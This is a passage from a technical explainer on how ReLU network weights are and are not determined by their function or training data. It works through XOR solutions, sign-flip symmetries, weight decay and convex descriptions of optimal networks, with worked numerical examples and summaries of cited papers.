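In solutions 2 and 5, the two neurons share a kink line through the origin and face opposite ways. In the other four, both neurons face the same way, and one neuron's kink line passes through a corner of the square.

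We can check solution 1 from the diagonal family and solution 5 from the anti-diagonal family on all four points. The responses are listed in the same order as the neurons above, before multiplication by the outgoing weights.

| Input | Label | Solution 1 responses | Solution 1 output | Solution 5 responses | Solution 5 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0, 2 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 | 0, 2 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 |
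| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 2 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 | 2, 0 | −2 − 0 + 1 = −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 | 0, 0 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 2, 4 | 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 | 0, 0 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |

### What the symmetries of the data predict

Reversing the sign of x₁ reverses all the labels, as noted earlier, and exchanges D and S. If we apply it to solution 2 and negate the output, we get

−(max(0, S) + max(0, −S) − 1) = −max(0, S) − max(0, −S) + 1

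which is solution 5. The same operation turns solution 1 into solution 4 and solution 3 into solution 6, so it exchanges the two families.

Reversing the signs of both inputs preserves the labels but turns D into −D and S into −S. This exchanges solution 1 with solution 3, and solution 4 with solution 6. In solutions 2 and 5, it only swaps the two neurons.

These operations only change signs, and neither Adam nor the random initialization favors one sign over the other, so training is equally likely to reach each symmetric copy. The convergence test doesn't change this, because the copies have the same loss. Solutions 2 and 5 should therefore be equally common, and so should solutions 1, 3, 4 and 6.

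| Solutions | Predicted runs for each | Observed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 85.5 | 83, 88 |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | 31.25 | 32, 25, 34, 34 |

The counts are consistent with chance. If chance alone divided the 171 runs between solutions 2 and 5, the split would be at least this uneven about 75% of the time. For the other four solutions, the counts would be at least this uneven about 60% of the time, so the low count of 25 needs no special explanation.

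No symmetry of the data turns solution 2 into solution 1, so the symmetry argument doesn't predict their relative frequency. Counting may explain much of the difference. If each neuron faced one way or the other at random, the two would face opposite ways half the time, making solution 2 twice as common as solution 1 or solution 3. The observed ratio is larger, about 2.7 to 1. Training may turn some neurons around, or runs may fail more often when both neurons start facing the same way.

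### Why solutions 1 to 3 agree on the data

On the square with the four data points as its corners, D lies between −2 and 2. The second neuron in solution 1, max(0, D + 2), has its kink at D = −2, at the very edge of this range. It is never silent inside the square, so we can replace it with D + 2:

2 max(0, D) − (D + 2) + 1 = 2 max(0, D) − D − 1

By the sign identity, D = max(0, D) − max(0, −D). Substituting this gives

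max(0, D) + max(0, −D) − 1

which is solution 2. In solution 3, max(0, 2 − D) equals 2 − D on the square, and the same steps again lead to solution 2. All three solutions therefore compute |D| − 1 at every point of the square. They differ only beyond it:

| D | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
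| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

For example, at (2, −2), where D = −4, solution 1 outputs 1 and the other two output 3. In all three solutions, the output is positive exactly when |D| is greater than 1, so the networks assign the same label to every input in the plane. Tests on distant inputs can therefore distinguish them only by their output values.

No two of the six solutions differ by an exact sign flip. In solution 1, both neurons have incoming weights (−1, 1), and their outgoing weights are 2 and −1. No set of these neurons has products of incoming and outgoing weights that sum to zero, so no set can be flipped. In solution 2 the products do sum to zero, but flipping both neurons only swaps them. Solutions 1 and 2 can replace each other on the data because the second neuron in solution 1 acts as a linear skip connection on those inputs.

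Fitting the four points doesn't force the second kink to be at the corner. The network

3 max(0, D) − 2 max(0, D + 1) + 1

also gives 1, −1 and 1 at D = −2, 0 and 2, but at D = −1 it gives 1 instead of 0. If training had stopped here, the network would have disagreed with solution 2 inside the square as well. A kink beyond the corner works too: 2 max(0, D) − max(0, D + 3) + 2 equals |D| − 1 throughout the square. So the data permit many positions for this kink, and the fact that nearly all the trained networks put it at the corner has to come from the training process. A preference for small weights is one candidate, although Theiss and colleagues use it only to choose among networks that compute the same function, and solutions 1 to 3 compute three different ones.

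The two families differ much more. On the square, the anti-diagonal solutions compute 1 − |S|, which equals the diagonal family's output, |D| − 1, exactly when |D| + |S| = 2. Since |D| + |S| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, the outputs match on the whole boundary of the square and nowhere inside it. At the center, the diagonal family outputs −1 and the anti-diagonal family outputs 1. The families assign different labels wherever |x₁| + |x₂| < 1, a diamond that covers half of the square.

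Checking the networks only on the four training points would reveal none of this. Adding test points along the edges would not help, because the outputs match there too.

### What an observer would say about the neurons

The table describes each neuron by the data points that activate it, where an input is "on" if it is 1 and "off" if it is −1. It also gives the label that each network outputs when neither neuron is active.

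| Solution | Label when both are silent | Pushes toward label 1 when | Pushes toward label 0 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | only x₂ is on | anything except only x₁ is on |
| 2 | 0 | only x₂ is on; only x₁ is on (one neuron each) | |
| 3 | 1 | only x₁ is on | anything except only x₂ is on |
| 4 | 0 | at least one is on | both are on |
| 5 | 1 | | both are on; both are off (one neuron each) |
| 6 | 0 | at least one is off | both are off |

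Solution 4 computes XOR the way textbooks describe it, as "one or the other, but not both." Solution 2 has one neuron that detects each way the inputs can differ. Solution 5 has one neuron that detects each way they can match, and it outputs 1 if neither fires.

These descriptions give conflicting accounts of how a network solves XOR. In solution 2, one neuron responds to the input (1, −1) and to no other data point, so it looks like the reason for the answer there. In solution 1, both neurons output zero at (1, −1), and the answer comes from the output bias. Anyone looking for a neuron that recognizes (1, −1) would find one in solution 2 but not in solution 1, although both networks compute the same function on the whole square.

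Intervening on the neurons doesn't settle the matter. If we set the second neuron's output to zero in solution 2, the network gets (1, −1) wrong and the other three points right. Doing the same in solution 1 changes the output to 2 max(0, D) + 1, so the network gets both same-sign points wrong and still gets (1, −1) right. The experiment correctly identifies what each neuron contributes to its own network, but the result from one network doesn't carry over to the other.

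How we describe even a single neuron depends on the threshold we choose. In solution 1, the neuron max(0, D + 2) outputs 0 at (1, −1), 2 at the two same-sign points and 4 at (−1, 1). If we count any output above 0 as active, the neuron fires for every input except "only x₁ is on", but if we raise the threshold to 3, it fires just for "only x₂ is on", which also describes the other neuron.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR and enumerated its circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that solve XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. These are all explanations of one network with fixed weights, whereas the six solutions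 are different networks. Some of the interpretations differ only in where they draw thresholds, so the total overstates the number of substantially different explanations. But the 85 circuits also differ in which parts of the network they use.

Some facts hold across several of the six solutions. Solutions 1 to 3 all have a kink line at D = 0, where the slope changes by 2, whether one neuron produces the whole change or two neurons produce half each. The anti-diagonal solutions share a kink line at S = 0 instead. The choice of family also affects comparisons of whole layers. Theiss and colleagues found that representational similarity matrices from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated.

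### Other training set-ups

Theiss and colleagues caution that the dominant solutions in their experiment might differ with other optimizers, learning rates, starting weights or training procedures. The equal frequencies within each group should be more robust than the list of solutions, since they hold for any training process that respects the symmetries of the data.

The balance between the groups could easily change. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* studies a setting in which the set of data points that activates one learned feature never contains the set that activates another. Solutions 2 and 5 have this property, but solutions 1, 3, 4 and 6 don't, because in each of them one neuron is active on a single data point and the other on that point and two more.

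With more neurons, a network doesn't have to choose between the families. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, consider networks without biases, which can't produce the constant −1 that solution 2 needs. The smallest optimal classifier of this kind has four neurons and computes

½(max(0, D) + max(0, −D) − max(0, S) − max(0, −S))

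This is the average of solutions 2 and 5, whose output biases cancel. It is positive whenever the inputs have opposite signs and negative whenever they have the same sign. It therefore extends the XOR rule to the whole plane, which neither solution does alone. Flipping the sign of one input and negating the output leaves it unchanged.

Training can find this arrangement in wide networks. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, analyze stochastic gradient descent on normally distributed inputs, where the label depends on the signs of two of many input coordinates. They prove that training sorts the neurons into four groups of nearly equal strength, one for each direction along the two diagonals. Every network then contains both families, but which neuron joins which group remains arbitrary. A neuron's group depends on the sign of its outgoing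 weight and the initial direction of its incoming weights.

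## Inputs the data never reaches

XOR solutions 1 to 3 give different outputs only outside the square, where there are no data points to distinguish them. The same can happen whenever the support, the set of inputs that the data distribution produces, doesn't cover the whole input space. The function's values on the support then determine less about each neuron than its values on all inputs would.

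### Four kinds of freedom

If every data point has x₃ = x₁ + x₂, as in a table that lists two amounts and their total, the data lie in a plane perpendicular to the vector (1, 1, −1). Adding a multiple of this vector to a neuron's incoming weights doesn't change the neuron's input on the data, because x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is zero there. With bias −1, the weights (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1) therefore give the same response to every data point, for example 2 at (3, 1, 4). The responses can differ off the plane, and at (3, 1, 0) they are 2, 6 and 0. The smallest weights with the same responses on the data are (⅔, −⅓, ⅓), which lie in the plane.

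The bias can also offset a change in the weights. If the inputs always add up to 1, as they do when exactly one input is 1 and the rest are 0, we can add any number t to every incoming weight and subtract t from the bias without changing the neuron's output.

A neuron that is active on all the data is just a linear term. For inputs between 0 and 4, the following three expressions all equal 2x + 2:

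- 2 max(0, x + 1)
- 2 max(0, x + 7) − 12
- −2 max(0, 5 − x) + 12

When a neuron's kink lies outside the data, the data determine neither where the kink is nor which side of it the neuron is active on. If there are several such neurons, the data constrain only the sum of their outputs. For example, when both inputs are positive, max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) equals max(0, x₁ + x₂), so two neurons that take one input each can replace one neuron that takes both.

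A neuron that is inactive on all the data is even less constrained. If the inputs lie between 0 and 4, the term 100 max(0, x − 6) is always zero, and it would still be zero with any other outgoing weight. At x = 7, however, it adds 100 to the output. An inactive neuron receives no gradient, so the position of its kink mostly reflects where it was when the neuron became inactive.

Kinks between data points can often move as well without changing the fit. Take inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with targets 0, 0, 0 and 2. The neuron a max(0, x − t) fits all four points with t = 2 and a = 2, with t = 2.5 and a = 4, or with t = 2.9 and a = 20. Adding a fifth point at x = 4 with target 5 would determine both t and a. The line through the last two points has slope 3 and reaches zero at x = 7/3, so a single neuron must have a = 3 and t = 7/3 to fit the data.

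Two neurons with kinks in the same gap between data points can still shift their kinks without changing the network's output on the data, however many points there are on either side. For example, max(0, x − 1.2) + max(0, x − 1.8) equals 2 max(0, x − 1.5) at every whole number, but at x = 1.5 the first expression gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.

The last three kinds of freedom have the same explanation. Neuron i contributes aᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) where it is active and nothing elsewhere. Neurons that are active on exactly the same data points therefore affect the fit only through the totals Σ aᵢwᵢ and Σ aᵢbᵢ. Their parameters can change without altering the fit as long as these totals stay the same and no neuron switches on or off at a data point.

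Even the totals can be partly undetermined if the neuron is active on few data points. A neuron with 100 inputs has 100 incoming weights and one bias, or 101 parameters. If it is active on only 10 data points, its responses there impose 10 equations, so its parameters can change slightly in at least 91 independent directions without changing the fit.

### More flips become possible

Flipping a neuron leaves a linear term to correct, and a neuron that is linear on the data can supply the correction. For inputs between −2 and 2, consider

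max(0, x − 1) + 3 max(0, x + 5)

The products aw are 1 and 3, so no set of these neurons is flippable on the whole line. But the second neuron is active on all the data, and we can flip the first by changing the second's outgoing weight to 4:

max(0, 1 − x) + 4 max(0, x + 5) − 6

Both versions give 9 at x = −2, 15 at x = 0 and 22 at x = 2. At x = −7, the original gives 0 and the new version gives 2.

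With more inputs, the always-active neuron's incoming weights must change to include the term that the flip removed. A large enough bias keeps the neuron active on any bounded data set, and the output bias absorbs the constant. In a one-layer network with a single output, one always-active neuron therefore lets us flip any combination of the other neurons without changing the output on the data. With m outputs, m such neurons are enough if their outgoing weight vectors are linearly independent. A silent neuron also works, because we can raise its bias until it is always active.

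When the data lie in a subspace, further flips are possible without any spare neuron. If x₃ = x₁ + x₂, the neurons max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₃) have the same sum as their mirror images, because their weight vectors add up to (1, 1, −1), a nonzero vector perpendicular to the data. At (3, −1, 2), both sums are 3. At (3, 1, 0), which is off the plane, the original neurons sum to 4 and their mirror images to 0.

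### What each neuron can compute, and at what cost

*Beyond Structural Symmetries*, by Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to the order of the neurons. If we train the same architecture twice, neuron 5 in one run may learn what neuron 12 learns in the other, because their positions are interchangeable. Some architectures fix part of each neuron's weights in advance to prevent this. In the paper, neurons are identifiable if each position learns the same feature in every run. This is a narrower use of the word, since it concerns which neuron learns which feature, not whether the features themselves are unique.

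In these architectures, neuron i has incoming weights fᵢ + dᵢ ⊙ wᵢ and no bias. The vectors fᵢ and dᵢ are fixed, wᵢ is trainable, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a zero in dᵢ freezes the corresponding weight. The neuron's effective function class is the set of functions it can produce on the support. The realization cost of a function is the length of the shortest wᵢ that produces it. Weight decay favors functions with low realization cost, so two neurons may consistently take different roles even when both could compute the same functions.

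If the data span a k-dimensional subspace, the incoming weights affect a neuron's responses only through the k numbers Uᵀ(fᵢ + dᵢ ⊙ wᵢ), where the columns of U form an orthonormal basis for the subspace. If the trainable weights can produce every combination of these numbers, the neuron can compute everything on these data that an unrestricted neuron can. This is often possible even if some inputs are blocked. For example, weights on correlated pixels may make up for a blocked pixel.

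This description works only if different values of the k numbers give different responses. With tanh, data that span the subspace are enough, because tanh never gives the same output for two different totals. With ReLU, they may not be enough, because ReLU gives zero for every negative total. Suppose the only data points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights (1, −1) and (1, −4) then both give the responses 1 and 0. If the data also include (0, −1), the weights give 1 and 4 there, so we can tell them apart.

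For ReLU, the paper therefore assumes that the support contains opposite pairs, x and −x, that span the subspace. This is enough because, by the sign identity, the response at x minus the response at −x equals the pre-activation at x.

The assumption that inputs come in opposite pairs is strong. Pixel brightness and the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so no such input except zero can have its opposite in the data. Bürgin and colleagues expect their results to extend to weaker conditions. On one-sided data, more weight vectors give the same responses, so their formula may overestimate a function's cost but can't underestimate it.

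### A four-input example

In the paper's example, each data point depends on two numbers, p and q. Its four inputs are p, εp, q and εq, for some ε between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 receives only the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only the second and third. All the frozen weights are zero.

To compute max(0, p), neuron 1 needs a weight of 1 on the first input. Neuron 2 receives p only as εp, so it needs a weight of 1/ε. For max(0, q), neuron 2 needs a weight of 1 and neuron 1 needs 1/ε.

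| ε | max(0, p) by neuron 1 | max(0, p) by neuron 2 | max(0, q) by neuron 1 | max(0, q) by neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | impossible | impossible | 1 |

At ε = 0.1, both neurons can compute both functions, but the squared weights sum to 2 if each neuron computes the function that needs smaller weights and to 200 if they swap. At ε = 1, swapping does not increase this sum, although the two neurons still read different inputs. So an architecture can give two neurons different inputs and still leave them interchangeable on the data.

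The cost also depends on the feature. At ε = 0.1, the cost of max(0, p + q) is about 10.05 for either neuron, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

In this example, it matters whether single inputs carry most of the variation in the data. The paper measures this by coherence, which is the largest squared length of any input axis's unit vector after projection onto the data's subspace. Here coherence is 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.5 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 0.1. The paper proves that when coherence is low enough, freezing random weights at zero makes little difference to the costs. Bürgin and colleagues expect coherence to be that low for real images and hidden layers.

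Freezing weights at large random values works better, because each neuron then starts from a different point and is penalized for moving away from it. But if many neurons share few dimensions, some of these starting points will be close together, and the neurons there can swap with little penalty. For m neurons and k dimensions, the paper's guaranteed smallest gap between starting points is proportional to √k · m^(−2/k).

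### Networks built to break the symmetry

Bürgin and colleagues tested whether neurons take the same roles in separate runs by training pairs of networks and interpolating between their weights. At the midpoint, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks. If the neuron at each position has learned the same feature in both networks, the averaged network should still work. Otherwise, averaging blends unrelated neurons.

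They did this with fully connected networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and with ResNets, image networks with skip connections, on small photographs (CIFAR-10), averaging the results over eight pairs for each architecture. With a random subset of weights frozen at zero, the networks still lost a lot of accuracy between the endpoints, as ordinary networks did. Freezing the weights at large random values made interpolation work in the fully connected networks and, to some extent, in the ResNets. When the researchers first matched neurons by the correlation of their activations, interpolation worked reasonably well for all the architectures, so the failures came largely from the order of the neurons.

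A second experiment used synthetic data with a controlled number of dimensions. The networks had 64 neurons per layer, with some weights frozen at random values. The table compares the drop in training accuracy at the midpoint with √k · 64^(−2/k), which sets the guaranteed gap.

| Data dimensions k | √k · 64^(−2/k) | Accuracy drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 |
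| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

The trend is as predicted, though each drop is an average over only two pairs. With the frozen weights at zero, swapping two neurons' roles would often have barely changed the size of the weights, and some swaps would have made them smaller. Training evidently hadn't found the assignment of roles with the smallest weights, so it only tends to favor assignments with small weights.

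In a third experiment, freezing most incoming weights at zero still allowed interpolation at high coherence, but not at low coherence. The target was max(0, p + q). The 20 inputs consisted of t copies of p, t copies of q and zeros elsewhere, and coherence was 1/t. Each incoming weight was trainable with probability 0.15 and otherwise frozen at zero.

This may be because few neurons receive both numbers unless the inputs are copied. With one copy of each number, a neuron receives both with probability 0.15², or about 2%, so every run has to use the same few neurons. With ten copies of each, the probability is (1 − 0.85¹⁰)², or about 65%, so many different sets of neurons could be used.

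Making neurons identifiable in this way can make the network less expressive. When the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, the network stays close to one with random, untrained features, and the paper proves that such networks can't approximate certain targets well. A neuron then has the same role in every run partly because the designer has already chosen most of its weights.

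### What a finite sample determines locally

For an ordinary network, we can test how much freedom a data set leaves in the weights. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) calls a set of weights locally identifiable from a list of inputs if every sufficiently close set that gives the same outputs on those inputs differs from the original only by positive rescaling.

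Their test measures how much each output on each data point changes when we slightly change each weight or bias. These measurements form a matrix with one row per output value and one column per parameter. The matrix's rank is the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the fitted values. Like the functional dimension, the rank can't exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. If the rank reaches this maximum, the weights are locally identifiable from the data, except on a measure-zero set of weights.

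The matrix needs at least as many rows as its maximum rank to reach that rank. The three-neuron, one-input network has 10 parameters and 3 hidden neurons, so the maximum rank is 10 − 3 = 7, and at least 7 data points are necessary.

If the rank is too low, the 2022 paper rules out local identifiability only under a further condition that is harder to compute. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) settles the question for almost all weights by showing that the nearby weights with the same fitted values form a smooth set whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the rank.

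The paper's smallest example is a single neuron, a max(0, wx + b) + c, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. It has four parameters and one rescaling symmetry, so the maximum rank is 3.

| Inputs that activate the neuron | Rank | Free directions besides rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Only 0, or only 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 1 |

When the neuron is inactive on all three inputs, the data determine only c. When it is active on all three, they determine a line but not the location of the kink. When it is active on one input, the kink can be anywhere in the gap between that input and its neighbor. The data determine every parameter up to rescaling only when the neuron is active on two inputs and inactive on the third.

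Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also computed the rank for trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width, from 1 to 85 neurons. They trained each network on 6,000 MNIST images and measured the rank on those images, on 20,000 test images and on 40,000 inputs of Gaussian noise. The rank nearly always reached its maximum on noise but fell below it on the digit images, and the gap grew with the size of the network.

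More digits would probably not have closed the gap in the smaller networks. In networks with up to about 21,000 parameters, the test images gave nearly the same rank as the training images, even though there were more than three times as many test images. Part of the gap is unavoidable because some pixels near the edges of MNIST images are always black. In a network of width 30, the 30 weights from each such pixel have no effect on the fit.

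The same trained weights can therefore be locally identifiable from noise but not from digits. Someone who can query the network on any input has a good chance of determining its weights, but many of them had no effect on its fit to the digits. When Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added strong noise to the training images and retrained, the rank on the training images came close to the maximum.

Even the maximum rank doesn't exclude flips: the triangular bump and its mirror version can both be locally identifiable from the same data.

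### Why tanh networks differ

A finite sample can determine much more about a tanh network. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, prove that for an architecture with P parameters, almost every choice of 2P + 1 inputs distinguishes all the functions the architecture can compute. Among networks with no disconnected or duplicate neurons, the outputs at those inputs also determine the weights, up to reordering and negating neurons. A network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output has 10 parameters, so 21 input values are enough, and they can all lie in an arbitrarily short interval.

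This works because tanh networks compute analytic functions, whose values on any interval determine them everywhere. A ReLU neuron can be exactly zero on one interval and nonzero on the next. On a line, max(0, x − t) is zero at every input in a finite set once t exceeds the largest, so no finite set of inputs can determine t for every such neuron.

The tanh result assumes exact outputs. If the outputs contain errors, the error at other inputs can be larger by a factor that depends on the networks and the chosen inputs. Grohs and Trödler note that this factor can be large. Because tanh is nearly linear around zero, a tanh neuron whose inputs all fall in that range is, in practice, almost as hard to identify as a ReLU neuron that is always active.

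## Which solution training selects

Many sets of neurons can compute the same function or fit the same data, but each training run ends with only one. Weight decay is the most obvious reason some sets might be more likely than others. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which in plain gradient descent is equivalent to adding a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Among networks that compute the same function, this penalty favors the one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases, called the minimum-norm solution.

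### Balanced weights and no cancellation

Let v stand for a neuron's incoming weights and bias together, and |v| for their combined length. The neuron adds |v|² + |a|² to the sum of squares. Positive scaling changes both terms but preserves the product |v||a|. Since

|v|² + |a|² = 2|v||a| + (|v| − |a|)²

the cost is lowest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, and it is then 2|v||a|. For example, the neuron with its kink at 1 in the first three-neuron network has w = 2, b = −2 and a = −1.5, which cost 4 + 4 + 2.25 = 10.25. Rescaling can reduce this to 2 × √8 × 1.5 ≈ 8.49.

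Without weight decay, training doesn't produce this balance. Because scaling leaves the loss L unchanged, v·∇ᵥL = a·∇ₐL. In gradient descent with very small steps, |v|² and |a|² therefore change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. Weight decay at rate λ makes the difference shrink like e^(−2λt).

Weight decay also penalizes neurons that cancel each other. The pair 7 max(0, x − 5) and −7 max(0, x − 5) has a penalty of at least 2 × 14 × √26 ≈ 143 but contributes nothing to the output, so setting all its weights to zero minimizes the penalty. Partial cancellation also increases the penalty. Two neurons with kinks at x = 1, incoming weights of ±1 and outgoing weights of −4 and 1 have a penalty of at least 14.1, while a single neuron can produce the same total bend of −3 with a penalty of 8.5.

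Theiss and colleagues combine these arguments into a lower bound. Any one-layer ReLU network that computes f costs at least

2 Σ (size of the jump) × √(1 + p²)

where the sum runs over the kink hyperplanes of f and p is each one's distance from the origin. A network reaches the bound exactly when its neurons are balanced, neurons on other hyperplanes have zero weights, and neurons that share a hyperplane don't cancel even partly. Duplicates are still allowed, because splitting an outgoing weight of 1 into 0.4 and 0.6 costs nothing extra once the copies are balanced.

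Some functions need linear terms that neurons placed at the functions' kinks can't produce, so no network representing them reaches the bound. The simplest is f(x) = x, which has no kinks. The pair max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x) computes it up to a constant for every t, with a penalty of at least 4√(1 + t²). The penalty is smallest at t = 0, so penalizing biases removes the arbitrary choice of threshold.

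### How the two orientations share a kink

A neuron and its mirror image have weights of the same length, so the norm doesn't favor either. If neurons of both orientations share a hyperplane, the minimum norm is the same however the jump is split between the two orientations, and only the affine remainder constrains the split.

For networks without an output bias, Theiss and colleagues prove that the shares are unique if the products aᵢ(wᵢ, bᵢ), one for each hyperplane, are linearly independent. All minimum-norm networks then have the same representational similarity matrix, at any width that allows the bound to be reached. With the output bias held fixed, all six XOR solutions meet the independence condition. In a network with one output and d inputs, at most d + 1 such products can be independent, so the condition can't hold for a function with more than d + 1 hyperplanes, although the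 shares may still be unique.

The triangular bump fails the condition because its three products sum to zero, and its shares aren't unique. Matching the remainder requires the same share t at all three kinks, but t can be anything from 0 to 1. Every such t gives the same minimum cost, 4 + 4√2 ≈ 9.66. At t = 1 all the neurons face right, and at t = 0 they all face left. Any value in between requires both orientations at every kink, so it takes six neurons. The minimum-norm networks thus have two possible similarity matrices at widths 3 to 5 and a continuous family from width 6 upward.

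These matrices can differ a lot. At x = 2, the squared length of the hidden layer's response is about 15.1 in the right-facing network, zero in the left-facing one and 7.5 in an even mixture of the two. So even with a norm penalty, adding neurons can make the representation less uniquely determined.

Many networks also have an output bias. If weight decay doesn't apply to it, only the slopes of the remainder have to match. The four-neuron bump whose outer neurons face each other then has the same penalty as the two three-neuron versions, and the continuous family begins at width 5. If weight decay does apply to the output bias, the penalty for that four-neuron version is 1 higher because its output bias is −1.

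With an unpenalized output bias, ties don't even require a flippable set. For example,

max(0, x + 1) − 3 max(0, x − 1) = max(0, −x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x) + 2

The products aw on the left are 1 and −3, so no set of these neurons is flippable. But we can flip the first neuron together with one third of the second, which adds one neuron. Both sides have the same minimum cost, 8√2 ≈ 11.3.

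In general, such a partial flip is possible if the layer has enough spare neurons and Σ λᵢaᵢwᵢ = 0 for some shares λᵢ between 0 and 1 that aren't all zero. With random weights, exact flips have probability zero, but partial flips are common. If a network has one output, 10 inputs and 20 neurons whose products aᵢwᵢ point in random directions, a partial flip exists with probability one half. With 40 neurons, the probability is over 99.9%.

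### Choosing between functions

Weight decay can also favor one network over another when both fit the data equally well but compute different functions. The table gives the minimum weight decay penalty for XOR solutions 1 and 2 and for two variants of solution 1 with the second kink in a different place. All four networks are scaled so that their outputs on the data are 1 and −1. D is x₂ − x₁, and the corner of the square is at D = −2.

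| Network | Position of the kinks | Minimum cost without the output bias |
|---|---|---|
| Solution 2 | D = 0 (both neurons) | 5.7 |
| Solution 1 | D = 0 and D = −2 | 10.6 |
| Variant | D = 0 and D = −1 | 15.4 |
| Variant | D = 0 and D = −3 | 12.3 |

Among networks with the same arrangement as solution 1, the total weight size is smallest when the second kink is exactly at the corner. A preference for small weights would therefore explain why the kink is there in nearly all the trained networks. But solution 2 has only about half the total weight size of solution 1, and 125 of the 296 successful runs still ended in solution 1 or one of its symmetric copies. Training seems to have found weights that were small for their arrangement without finding the arrangement that allows the smallest weights.

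### Convex descriptions of the best networks

With weight decay, we can describe all the optimal one-layer networks for a data set at once, using an equivalent convex problem. In a convex problem, the average of two solutions is never worse than the average of their losses. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2025), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, build on a description that Mishkin and Pilanci published in 2023. For a single output, the conversion works as follows:

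1. Sort the possible neurons by the set of data points that activates them. A hyperplane can separate the data in only finitely many ways, so there are finitely many such sets.
2. Multiply each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the size of its outgoing weight to get a single vector, u. On the data points that activate the neuron, its contribution is linear in u.
3. Balance the neuron. Its penalty is then proportional to the length of u.
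4. For each set of data points, choose one vector for positive outgoing weights and one for negative ones. Linear inequalities ensure that each vector activates the intended points.

Among optimal networks, the vector for each set and sign has only one possible direction. If two optimal networks used different directions, averaging the networks would give a vector shorter than the average of the two lengths, while the loss on the data would be no higher. The average would then be better than either optimum, which is impossible. Weight decay therefore prevents neurons active on the same data points from trading weights freely, as they could in the previous section.

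If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, all optimal networks have the same outputs on the data. They can differ only in how much of each direction they use, and the allowed amounts form a polytope, a region with flat sides. This holds once the network is wide enough, and having as many neurons as data points is always enough.

Kim and colleagues give an example with several optima. The data points are x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1. The network has no output bias, and the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of squared weights and biases. Working through the problem gives an optimal output of 0.95 at both points, and two basic ways to produce it:

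- one neuron with w = 0, whose output is 0.95 everywhere
- two neurons, 0.475 max(0, ½ + (√3/2)x) + 0.475 max(0, ½ − (√3/2)x), with kinks at about ±0.58.

Each has a sum of squares of 1.9 when balanced. Any mixture of the two is also optimal.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at ±√3 | Output at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Even mixture | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.65 |
| Two kinks | 0.475 | 0.95 | 4.35 |

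With one neuron, only the constant solution is possible. With two, both basic solutions are possible, but every path between them passes through worse networks. With three, mixtures of the two solutions connect them. Kim and colleagues prove that the pattern holds in general. At the smallest sufficient width there are finitely many optimal networks, one more neuron creates continuous families of them, and all the optima are connected once there are more neurons than data points.

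The tie depends on the exact positions of the data points. If they were at −r and r, with r > 1, the two-kink solution's penalty would be 2/√(1 + r²) times that of the constant solution for the same outputs. It would be higher below r = √3 and lower above it. Kim and colleagues conjecture that data sets with more than one minimum-norm interpolator (a function that fits the data exactly with the lowest penalty) have measure zero.

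Even a unique function wouldn't make the neurons unique. Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion proved in 2023 that data with one input variable have a unique minimum-norm interpolator if the network has an unpenalized linear skip connection and the penalty includes the hidden biases. But the skip connection can correct any sign flip without increasing the penalty, so the side on which each neuron is active remains arbitrary. The function itself may not be unique if the network has no skip connection or no biases, or if the data have two input variables. Kim and colleagues used gradient descent to train 10-neuron networks without a skip connection on five specially constructed data points, and obtained different members of a continuous family of optimal functions.

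### What noisy SGD keeps

Even when we know which networks are optimal, training may not reach them. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* studies infinitely wide one-layer networks trained with squared error, weight decay and a little random noise in each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and describes where training ends up as the noise goes to zero.

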